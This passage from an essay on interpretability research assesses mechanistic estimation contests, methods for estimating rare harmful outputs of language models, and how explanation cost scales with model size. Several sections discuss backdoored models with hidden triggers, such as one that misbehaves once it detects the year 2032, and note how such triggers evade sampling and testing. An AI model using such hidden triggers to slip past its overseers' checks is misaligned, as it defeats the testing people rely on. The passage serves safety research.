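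We can't rule out that an unpublished mechanistic method did better. Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors too low for any published method to explain, and both disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the entries. The entry that then took first place has less than a quarter of the error of the best published one, and its author hasn't described how it works. Contestants submit their code to AIcrowd, so AIcrowd's statement that sampling did best is stronger evidence on this point than the census.

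Phase 1 doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which allows any constant factor. An eightfold disadvantage could be such a factor, but a disadvantage that kept growing with depth would be harder to reconcile with the principle. The result poses more of a challenge to a bolder conjecture in ARC's May paper, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, including clever forms of sampling. Contestants had less than two months, so their failure to find such a method for 32 layers is only modest evidence that none exists.

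### What a Phase 2 win would show

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Their depth-to-width ratio is 1/64, the same as in the 4-layer, width-256 networks on which ARC reported its large advantages. ARC had announced before Phase 1 that the setup would probably change. Still, a win for mechanistic methods on these networks would be weaker evidence than a win in Phase 1 would have been, because the organizers chose the networks after seeing sampling win.

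A measurement by jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling, using equal compute, on networks of various sizes. At the Phase 1 size, the two were about even. At width 1,024, the analytic method remained competitive up to a depth of 48 or more, so 16 layers should be well within its range. But the sampler ran only twice as many inputs as the network's width, or 2,048 at width 1,024. The Phase 2 budget allows about 65,000, and the analytic method can't use the extra compute without moving to higher orders.

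So beating plain sampling in Phase 2 would be unsurprising. Beating the best structured sampling would be more impressive, but it might be only 1.2 times as likely if proof-grade interpretability will eventually work as if it won't. That would raise a 10% estimate of eventual success to 12%. Random networks are too far from the goal to justify a larger increase. If the winners combine sampling with mechanistic estimates, ARC's own judgment will be informative. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC promises a separate prize for ideas that improve understanding and says it is less interested in heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

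The stricter Phase 2 rules should make the comparison fairer. In Phase 1, one participant disclosed a flaw in the operation counter that let programs draw roughly twice as many samples within the operation limit. Programs now have to perform every calculation through the counter, and AIcrowd can disqualify those that don't.

### Moving on to trained networks

The next result that should substantially change the case for proof-grade interpretability is an estimator that beats sampling on networks in which every layer has been trained. ARC suspects that the estimator will need advice about which high-order cumulants matter, because it can't track them all. One idea is for the advice to describe a pattern in the weights, so that the estimator can treat the rest as random. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated, because weights with no visible pattern could still produce patterned results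 when the network runs.

ARC's paper cites a 2022 study in which Fischer and colleagues used covariance propagation to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. ARC itself trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using mechanistic estimates of the error instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC suggests that its estimates may become less accurate as the network moves away from its random starting point.

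A small experiment could check this. Researchers would save copies of a network throughout training, apply the existing algorithm to each, and record when sampling starts to outperform it. If the algorithm beat sampling for most of training, learned structure would be less of an obstacle than ARC expects. If sampling overtook it after a few training steps, beating sampling on trained networks would depend almost entirely on the advice.

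A full test could use 50 networks with 4 hidden layers and width 256, trained from different seeds on a task with Gaussian inputs. The advice would have to be no longer than the weights and take no more computation to build than training did. Once the advice was final, an outsider would shift the input distribution in randomly chosen directions and ask for the average loss after each shift. These shifts would serve as the contexts in the matching sampling principle, since the advice couldn't contain the answers in advance. To pass, the estimator would need a lower average error than the best structured sampling method from the contest, using the same computation per question.

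The researchers should also run the estimator without the advice. Training sometimes changes each weight in a wide network only slightly, and a method designed for random networks might then pass the test without using any information about what the network had learned. A pass would count only if the estimator failed without the advice.

A pass would show that researchers can extract advice automatically, with a reasonable amount of computation, and use it to answer new questions about a trained network. A pass might be four times as likely if proof-grade interpretability will eventually work as if it won't, which would raise a 10% estimate that it will work to about 31%. A failure would be hard to interpret, because ARC expects this step to be much more difficult than the one it has completed. It would be stronger evidence if the estimator still did worse than sampling after researchers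 gave it far more computation for building advice, because a shortage of computation would then no longer explain the failure.

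## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A network's average output reveals little about its worst behavior. The probability of a dangerous output is more useful for safety, but it may be too low for such an output to appear in any sample a developer can practically collect. Even at a probability of 10⁻⁸ per query, a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce about ten dangerous outputs daily. Estimating such probabilities is closer to the purpose of proof-grade interpretability than any other intermediate test.

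It is also where sampling is weakest. With p = 10⁻⁸ and N = 1 million random inputs, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous output is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ pN = 1%.

In 99 cases out of 100, the developer sees no dangerous outputs and estimates the probability as zero. Otherwise, the developer nearly always sees exactly one, and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too high. The standard error is √(p/N) = 10⁻⁷, ten times the true probability. Reducing it to a tenth of the true probability would take ten billion inputs.

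Developers therefore search for inputs that cause failures. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) objects that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. To find this failure by search, testers would have to forge documents from 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton would instead randomize the details that testers can't get right, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the documents would be convincing. An estimator that analyzed the model's internals might then detect the dangerous branch before anyone found an input that activates it.

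### How structure replaces samples

ARC illustrates the possible reduction in sampling with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and seeing one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million runs.

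Three million runs, a million for each condition, is a bare minimum. A million runs have only a 63% chance of including a given condition at least once, so the product of the three estimates would be zero about three-quarters of the time. With 100 million runs for each condition, the typical error of the product falls to about 17%. The total of 300 million runs is still less than a billionth of 10¹⁸.

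The estimate is valid only if the conditions are independent. For example, the three conditions might be that the output contains malicious code, that the code contacts an outside server, and that it deletes its own logs. If a hidden trigger causes all three together in one of every thousand cases of the first condition, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. A few million runs would almost certainly not reveal this, because the three conditions would occur together only about once in a billion runs.

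The error is also likely to be a dangerous underestimate. A model that learned to pursue a harmful goal in training could meet all three conditions at once because each serves that goal. ARC wants the assumption of independence to be based on an understanding of the model and its inputs, with any shared causes included in the advice. But if the advice left out the trigger, the estimate would be far too low, and ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the mistake.

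### The first benchmark on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this problem on trained language models. It used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. The harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model giving its top score for the next token to a particular target, such as "tree".

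The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python tokens ending with a colon, English words, Spanish tokens, and capital letters after "He screamed". Apart from a few fixed tokens, the researchers drew each token independently of the others, so they knew the probability of every input exactly. They developed and finalized their methods on four of the distributions before testing on the other four. The results were similar on both sets.

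Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once under naive sampling. The measured probabilities are themselves imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency is typically off by about half.

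Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target more common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each input x:

P(target) = E[ p(x)/q(x) · h(x) ], with x drawn from q.

Here p(x) is the input's original probability, and h(x) is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a model outputs "tree" only when two particular words appear in two particular positions, each with probability 1/1,000. The true probability of "tree" is 10⁻⁶. If q raises the probability of each word to 1/2, a quarter of the inputs produce "tree", each with weight (1/500)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶. The average is again 10⁻⁶, and a thousand runs are enough to estimate it within about 5%.

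Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates, separately for each position, how much each possible token would raise the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore find combinations, such as two tokens that matter only when they match. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from a method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training.

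The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target, so they don't need to find an input that produces it. The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the final activation from each run into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 runs into more than four billion artificial activations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. In an idealized case with a target probability of 10⁻⁸, QLD needs about 10,000 runs if both parts contribute equally to the target, and 28,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, it needs 100 million,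 as many as sampling does.

QLD also assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For example, a number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero is uncorrelated with its own square, even though the number determines the square. Pairing numbers with squares at random would create many combinations that never occur.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

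p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row gives the loss from guessing the best single constant for every target, which is about all that naive sampling could achieve here.

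| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. But even the best method was inaccurate. By a second measure, based on squared errors in the logarithm, the typical error on the four-layer model was a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the best constant estimate.

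QLD easily beat naive sampling but still lost to methods that search for triggering inputs without explaining anything, so beating naive sampling is too weak a test for a mechanistic method. More compute wouldn't have closed the gap. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its performance leveled off while still worse than importance sampling's, which they attribute to QLD's assumption of independence.

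They remain interested in alternatives to importance sampling because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when no search can find an input that produces it. The cryptographic function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits, and no one has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen string. But if we treat the output as random, the probability that an input gives that string is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also means finding bad inputs and training on them, as developers already do, whereas lowering an estimate based on the model's internals might remove a behavior that no search had found.

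In his 2025 talk, Hilton said black-box methods were still "kind of in the lead". He also called the division between black-box and white-box methods somewhat arbitrary, since the importance-sampling methods use gradients and QLD uses only the last layer. Neither QLD nor GLD explains how the earlier layers produce the activations, so their worse results are only weak evidence against methods that would explain this.

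### When the score decides the winner

Importance sampling's lead depended partly on the fitted adjustment. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often return zero for the rarest targets because they find no input that produces them. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

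Parulekar and Liu tested a third approach, called multilevel splitting, on the same benchmark. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Their version starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies the survivors, varies them at random and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. If 100 of 1,000 activations survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁸, or 10⁻⁸.

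The method varies activations instead of text, so it needs an assumption about which activations real inputs produce. Parulekar and Liu assume a distribution with more extreme values than a bell curve. In tuning, configurations that used a bell curve typically had about five times the loss. The assumed distribution still differed from the real one, which caused some severe underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal strings.

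They also introduced a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the loss penalized both about equally, multilevel splitting beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better than multilevel splitting. An auditor worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer QLD, but QLD did better because of its bias, so this result is not evidence that it describes the model better.

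Anyone setting a test should therefore decide in advance how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The baselines should also include multilevel splitting, which, like QLD, works on the last layer and doesn't explain how the rest of the network produces the rare output.

### Rare outputs of random networks

Mechanistic estimates have done best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC applied cumulant propagation to random ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. ARC replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output equals the probability that the input exceeds 3.

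ARC's third-order method used about as much computation as sampling with N = 5,695 runs. Sampling does worse than a guess of zero once the probability falls below 1/N. At probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million, ARC reports that its method sometimes had a relative error below 30%. Sampling's relative error there would be about 1,000%, and it would need some six million runs to reach 30%. ARC's method outperformed all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

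As with average outputs, the method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, the value compared with the threshold could follow a standard bell curve, except that a hidden trigger sets it to 10 on one input in 100 million. With the threshold at 6, the bell curve would contribute a probability of about 10⁻⁹ and the trigger another 10⁻⁸. But the trigger would raise the variance by only one part in a million and the fourth-order cumulant by about 0.0001, so correcting for these changes would still leave the estimate about eleven times too low. The estimator would need advice that identified the trigger.

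### Forecasting from the worst queries

Black-box methods already produce forecasts for commercial models. A chatbot usually chooses its words with some randomness, so even a query that it normally refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Measuring it shows which queries came close to succeeding, even if none did.

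The forecast extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that under certain conditions

−log Q(n) ≈ c · n⁻ᵏ

when n is large. The researchers estimate c and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. As an illustration, suppose that one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. Shrinking it by a quarter for each further factor of ten gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ for one query in 10,000 and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for one in 100,000.

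Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model, because sampling many answers to every query takes a lot of compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

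Across all settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time.

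The forecasts assume that users' queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the pattern in the ten worst queries continues. The researchers checked that pattern over at most three orders of magnitude, and a different test set could give a noticeably different line. The 2032 model would violate the second assumption. If no test query resembled its trigger, the ten worst queries would contain no information about it.

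Angell, Singhal and colleagues extend black-box estimation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) by applying importance sampling to the answers to a single query. They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample harmful answers from it and reweight them to match the original model. They can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

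*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts cause severe overuse of computing resources in ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The probabilities varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution. A mechanistic method for trained models will have to compete with methods like this one, which don't require an explanation of the model or, in some cases, access to its weights.

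### A correct probability on the wrong inputs

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the input distribution it was made for. If the distribution changes but no input becomes more than R times as likely, the probability of a catastrophe can't rise by more than a factor of R. But R can be enormous for text. A specific 20-word prompt might have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ among random prompts, and an attacker who sends it every time would make it 10⁶⁰ times as likely.

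Two models with the same failure probability can therefore pose very different risks. The first might fail on one input in 100 million, with no pattern to the failures. The second might fail whenever the date is in 2032, in a distribution where one document in 100 million has such a date. Both estimates would be 10⁻⁸. In January 2032, the first model might still fail about that often, while the second would fail on almost every input.

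An audience member raised this objection with Hilton, asking why a probability on ordinary inputs should be informative about adversarial ones. He replied that any adversarial training has the same problem, because someone has to come up with plausible situations to train against. Estimation makes this easier, since a distribution only has to include the dangerous situation somewhere. Developers could also recalculate the probability for each new distribution they were worried about, but they would still miss any situation that all their distributions left out.

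Very broad distributions create two further difficulties. If a document must get ten details right to convince the model, and only one of 100 options works for each detail, a random document succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰. No one could check an estimate that small by brute force, so developers would have to trust a method tested on more common events. Wu and Hilton also point out that a broad distribution could trigger the alarm by accident. Developers would need a definition of catastrophe so demanding that no model could meet it by chance.

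### A test on trained language models

A convincing test needs rare outputs whose true probabilities the judges know. The judges can get these in two practical ways. For probabilities down to 10⁻⁸, they can use brute force. Running ten billion 30-token inputs through a model with 70 million parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or five days on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. This would measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within about 10%.

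For rarer outputs, an outsider could train a hidden trigger into the model. If the trigger consists of four details, each chosen at random from 1,000 options, it appears with probability 10⁻¹². The model might also respond to partial matches, which are much more common. If it responded to 1% of inputs with exactly three of the four details, the true probability of the output would be about 40 times higher. Since the outsider knows the trigger, they can sample separately from inputs with four, three or fewer matching details and weight the results by how common each group is. They should also include models without a trigger, to count false alarms.

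The inputs should be readable text generated from templates or by a second language model, and the outsider should choose them after the estimation method is final. The estimator would receive the weights, the input distribution and advice that took no more computation to build than training did. If the advice draws on training data, competing methods should get the same data. Otherwise the estimator could outperform them by finding the examples that taught the model the trigger, as in the experiment where a text search could reveal a hidden goal.

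With the same total compute, the estimator should outperform multilevel splitting, extrapolation from the worst queries, and importance sampling guided by current red-teaming tools. A reasonable threshold would be that at least 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of three of the true probability, with no adjustment based on the true answers. The test should include some triggers that none of the searches can find, since a mechanistic method is most needed for these. The outsider should also make some of the trigger's details more common and ask for new estimates, to check that the method has identified the cause and not just the original probability.

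Such a pass might be five times as likely if proof-grade interpretability will eventually work as if it won't, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 36%. The factor shouldn't be much larger, because planted triggers may be tidier than anything that arises in ordinary training. If the estimator failed only on the triggers, its advice would be the likely weak point. If it also failed on the ordinary rare outputs after years of work by several teams, that would be stronger evidence against ARC's program, because searches can already estimate the probabilities of some of those outputs without any explanation.

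## Measuring how explanation cost grows with model size

Passing any of the tests described so far would show what researchers can do with networks of one size, so the case for proof-grade interpretability also depends on how fast explanation cost grows with model size. Explanation cost here means everything needed to find, write down and check an explanation.

Suppose a team explains a network with a million parameters for $1,000. A model with a trillion parameters is a million times larger. If the cost grows with the square root of size, explaining the larger model would cost $1 million. If it grows in proportion to size, it would cost $1 billion, which a large developer could afford. If it grows with the square of size, it would cost $1 quadrillion, several times the world's annual economic output. Success on the small network is consistent with all three growth rates, so the team would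 have to repeat the work at several sizes to learn which is right. A reliable measurement of how cost grows could therefore be stronger evidence than any single success, and unlike most single failures, it could also count heavily against the program.

### Drawing the curve

Researchers first choose a model family (models that differ in size but share a design and training data), a task, and a quality standard such as "estimates the accuracy to within one percentage point". They explain models of at least five sizes to that standard and record the cost of each explanation, including failed attempts. Then they fit a power law,

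cost = a · Nᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. With b = 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to explain, and with b = 2 it costs a hundred times as much.

Better methods can lower *a* without changing *b*. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds circuits about as accurately as leading methods with a fraction of the computation. That is useful, but reducing computation at one model size doesn't show how explanation cost grows with size.

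The uncertainty in b matters as much as b itself. Suppose five models range from 10 million to a billion parameters, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the recorded costs typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of two. The 95% confidence interval for b is then about ±0.6. The predicted cost for a trillion-parameter model could be wrong by a factor of nearly 300 in either direction, even if the power law holds up to that size. Using five models that range from 10 million to 100 billion parameters, with the same even spacing, would halve the interval to ±0.3.

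A good safeguard is to leave the largest model out of the fit, publish a prediction of its cost, and only then explain it.

### What to count as cost

The compute needed to check an explanation is the easiest requirement to measure but, as in the toy proofs, it doesn't include the work of finding one. An explanation that is easy to check could still be very hard to find, just as a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly but nobody has a practical way to recover them from their product.

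Length in bits has the same weakness, and its exponent can be at most 1 however long the search took, because ARC allows advice no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. Copying out the weights would give an exponent of exactly 1 without explaining anything.

Human hours include the search, but people learn as they go. A team that starts with the smallest model will know what to look for in the next one, so its hours will grow too slowly with model size and make the exponent look too low. Using a new team for each size would avoid this but would be very expensive. Hours also don't account for the number of people available. A job that takes 10,000 years of specialist work is out of reach for a field with a few dozen specialists, whatever the budget.

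AI agents avoid some of these problems. The same agent can start afresh on each model, and its operator can count every token it uses. But prices fall and agents improve, so a dollar-cost curve that used a 2026 agent for the small models and a 2027 agent for the large ones would mix the effect of model size with the effect of those changes. Failed attempts also cost money. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 8% on a model ten times larger, each correct explanation costs ten times as much even at a constant price per attempt, which adds 1 to the exponent.

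The least misleading choice is probably total computation, including the search and the failures, with human hours reported separately.

### The exponent that keeps explanations affordable

Developers already pay for training, so training compute is a natural yardstick. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or C ≈ 6ND for D tokens. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and

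C ≈ 120N².

If explaining a model with N₀ parameters costs r times as much as training it, then for a model with N parameters

explanation cost ÷ training cost = r · (N/N₀)ᵇ⁻².

An explanation method therefore remains practical if its exponent is 2 or less. The table below assumes the two costs are equal (r = 1) at 1,000 parameters.

| Exponent b | Explanation cost relative to training, at 10¹² parameters |
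|---|---|
| 1 | One billionth |
| 1.5 | 1/30,000 |
| 2 | Equal |
| 2.1 | 8 times |
| 2.5 | 30,000 times |
| 3 | A billion times |

Small differences in b matter because the model grows by a factor of a billion. A developer might accept b = 2.1 for an important model, but not b = 2.5.

The "train and explain" version of ARC's matching sampling principle has the same threshold, since it allows the search for advice at most a constant multiple of the training time. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls his bet that explaining is not much harder than finding "a bold hypothesis about the scaling laws for finding vs explaining phenomena". He is optimistic because mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. This is some evidence that the two costs can be similar for discoveries that people can make by hand, but it is weak evidence about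 the exponent, because gradient descent finds far more complicated things than mathematicians do.

The threshold of 2 rests on several assumptions, the most fragile being that explaining a small network takes as many resources as training it. Training a network with a few hundred parameters takes very little computation, yet ARC still lacks an adequate estimate for its 432-parameter AlgZoo network after much skilled work. If explaining a 1,000-parameter network takes a million times the resources of training it, the exponent must be 1.33 or lower for explanation to take no more resources than training at a trillion parameters.

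The threshold also depends on how much data developers use. If they train every model size on the same amount of data, training compute grows only in proportion to N, and the threshold falls to 1. The Pythia models, which are among the most convenient for this experiment, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so an exponent of 1.5 measured on them would mean that the resources needed for explanation grow faster than training compute. The threshold of 2 applies only to a model family whose training data grew with model size.

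The calculation also assumes that one explanation per model is enough. A developer who keeps retraining a model may have to keep updating its explanation.

### Circuits in models of different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to following the procedure. The researchers looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing pronouns, making verbs agree with subjects, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Each circuit had to keep at least 80% of the model's performance.

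Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verbs, and 0.9 for years. But these correlations don't give the exponent relating circuit size to model size. For models of sizes 1, 2 and 3, circuits with 10, 11 and 12 components would correlate perfectly with size, and so would circuits with 10, 1,000 and 1,990. The averages also cover checkpoints from throughout training, including early ones where the model can't yet do the task. Tigges and colleagues say circuits from those early checkpoints generally mean little.

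The number of components is also only a rough measure of the effort an explanation takes. The method Tigges and colleagues used to locate circuits needs the same number of passes through a model of any size, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to N. More accurate methods test connections by intervening on them, and the number of passes grows with the model. If depth and width both grow as N^(1/3), the number of attention heads grows as N^(2/3) and the number of possible connections as N^(4/3). Testing each connection with a separate pass would then take computation of order N^(7/3). That exponent, about 2.3, is above the threshold, and researchers would still have to explain what the circuit does. Tigges and colleagues used the method that needs less computation and still left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models to save computation.

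More encouragingly, after working out the three-step algorithm Pythia-160M uses to identify indirect objects, they found that the larger models mostly used it too. If the same explanation keeps applying, researchers could do the hard work of finding it once, on a small model, and then only confirm it on larger ones. Even on this simple task, though, the larger models' circuits included heads that detect repeated names, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacked.

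In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, matches the right answer to a multiple-choice question with the letter that labels it. Standard techniques worked at this size. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the components' total positive direct effect on the right letter.

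Understanding what the heads represent was harder. Some heads seemed to detect "the Nth item in a list", but this only partly explained their behavior when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The effort needed to locate the important components therefore stayed manageable at 70 billion parameters, but the explanation of what they do was not good enough for a proof or an estimate.

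No one can extend this study into a curve across model sizes within the Chinchilla family, because the smaller models lack the skill being explained. Scored on the answer's letter, the 7-billion-parameter model got 26% of questions right, about what guessing would achieve, and the 70-billion-parameter model got 68%.

### Sparse autoencoders and their unexplained remainder

The best-measured curves in interpretability show how a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, the part of a model's activations that its features fail to reproduce, falls as researchers add features.

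Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on GPT-4 at OpenAI. With n features in total and k active at a time, they fitted the error as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. With 32 active features, this simplifies to roughly

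L ≈ 1.5 · n^(−0.16) + 0.20.

Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many features. The training data also has to grow, roughly as n^0.65, so the computation rises more than a thousandfold. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents, between 0.12 and 0.18, for a different kind of data, numerical summaries of scientific abstracts.

The second term doesn't fall as n increases. If the formula holds for larger autoencoders, about a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activations would remain unexplained however many features researchers added. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise with no structure. This floor matters more to a cost curve than the exponent does, because adding features would never meet a standard that required a lower error. Noise would be a bigger problem for a proof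 than for a mechanistic estimate, as it was in the toy models.

The remainder's measured effect on the model's predictions depends on the measure used. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On the more common measure, where 0% means as much damage as setting the activations to zero and 100% means no damage, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%.

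These curves vary the autoencoder but hold the model fixed. Measuring how explanation scales with model size requires varying the model, which Gao and colleagues did using a series of smaller models built like GPT-4. With k fixed, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as features were added. Suppose again that depth and width each grow as N^(1/3), and that researchers train an autoencoder for every layer. By a rough calculation, the total computation is then of order n^1.65 · N^(2/3), which stays within N² only if the number of features, n, grows no faster than about N^0.8.

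Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, were pessimistic about this total. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The loss again fell approximately as a power law in compute. But on a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder never became active, compared with 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. The largest had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that became active.

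Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that doing so in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Rare concepts add to the total because, they expected, a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The rare triggers that matter most for safety could therefore take the most compute to find this way. Later training methods wasted fewer features (only 7% were dead in OpenAI's largest autoencoder), which reduces the compute needed, but the dictionaries would still have to be enormous.

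### Models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with interpretability built in, reports curves that point the other way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its approach. They labeled the training text with a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts and inserted a "concept module" just before the model's output layer. The module splits the score of each possible next token into three parts that add up exactly:

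score = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

Known concepts come from the library, the model forms the discovered ones during training, and the residual is whatever neither covers.

The researchers trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets and tracked four measures. As compute increased, the module detected the labeled concepts more accurately and kept known and discovered concepts more distinct. The concepts also accounted for more of each prediction, and their directions matched their labels better. The researchers then used fits to the small models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Three measures were close to the predictions, and the fourth was better than predicted. A curve for explanation cost needs the same kind of test, on a larger model held out from the fit.

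The module's share of all parameters also fell, from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B, mostly because the library stays the same size. With a fixed library, the module grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the network grows with its depth and the square of its width. If larger models needed larger libraries, the share would fall more slowly or might not fall at all.

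These are a company's results about its own product, so I expect outside replications to matter more than usual. The larger problem for proof-grade interpretability is that the exact sum explains only the last step, from concepts to scores. It doesn't explain how the dozens of layers before the module, where nearly all the computation happens, determine which concepts are present. A prediction that runs through "discovered" concepts also counts as explained even if nobody knows what those concepts mean. The curves show that the quality of a built-in interface improves, but they don't show that the effort needed to explain a network stays low.

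Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Size did more to improve the detection and separation of concepts, while data did more to align them with their labels. Fits that used total compute alone accounted for 49% to 75% of the variation between models, and fits with separate terms for size and data accounted for 62% to 94%. Explanation cost could also depend on both. If it grows as Nᵖ · D^q, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data, and data grows in proportion to size, then explanation cost grows no faster than training compute when p + q ≤ 2. Experiments on Pythia can measure only p, because its models were all trained on the same amount of data.

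### What automated explanations cost

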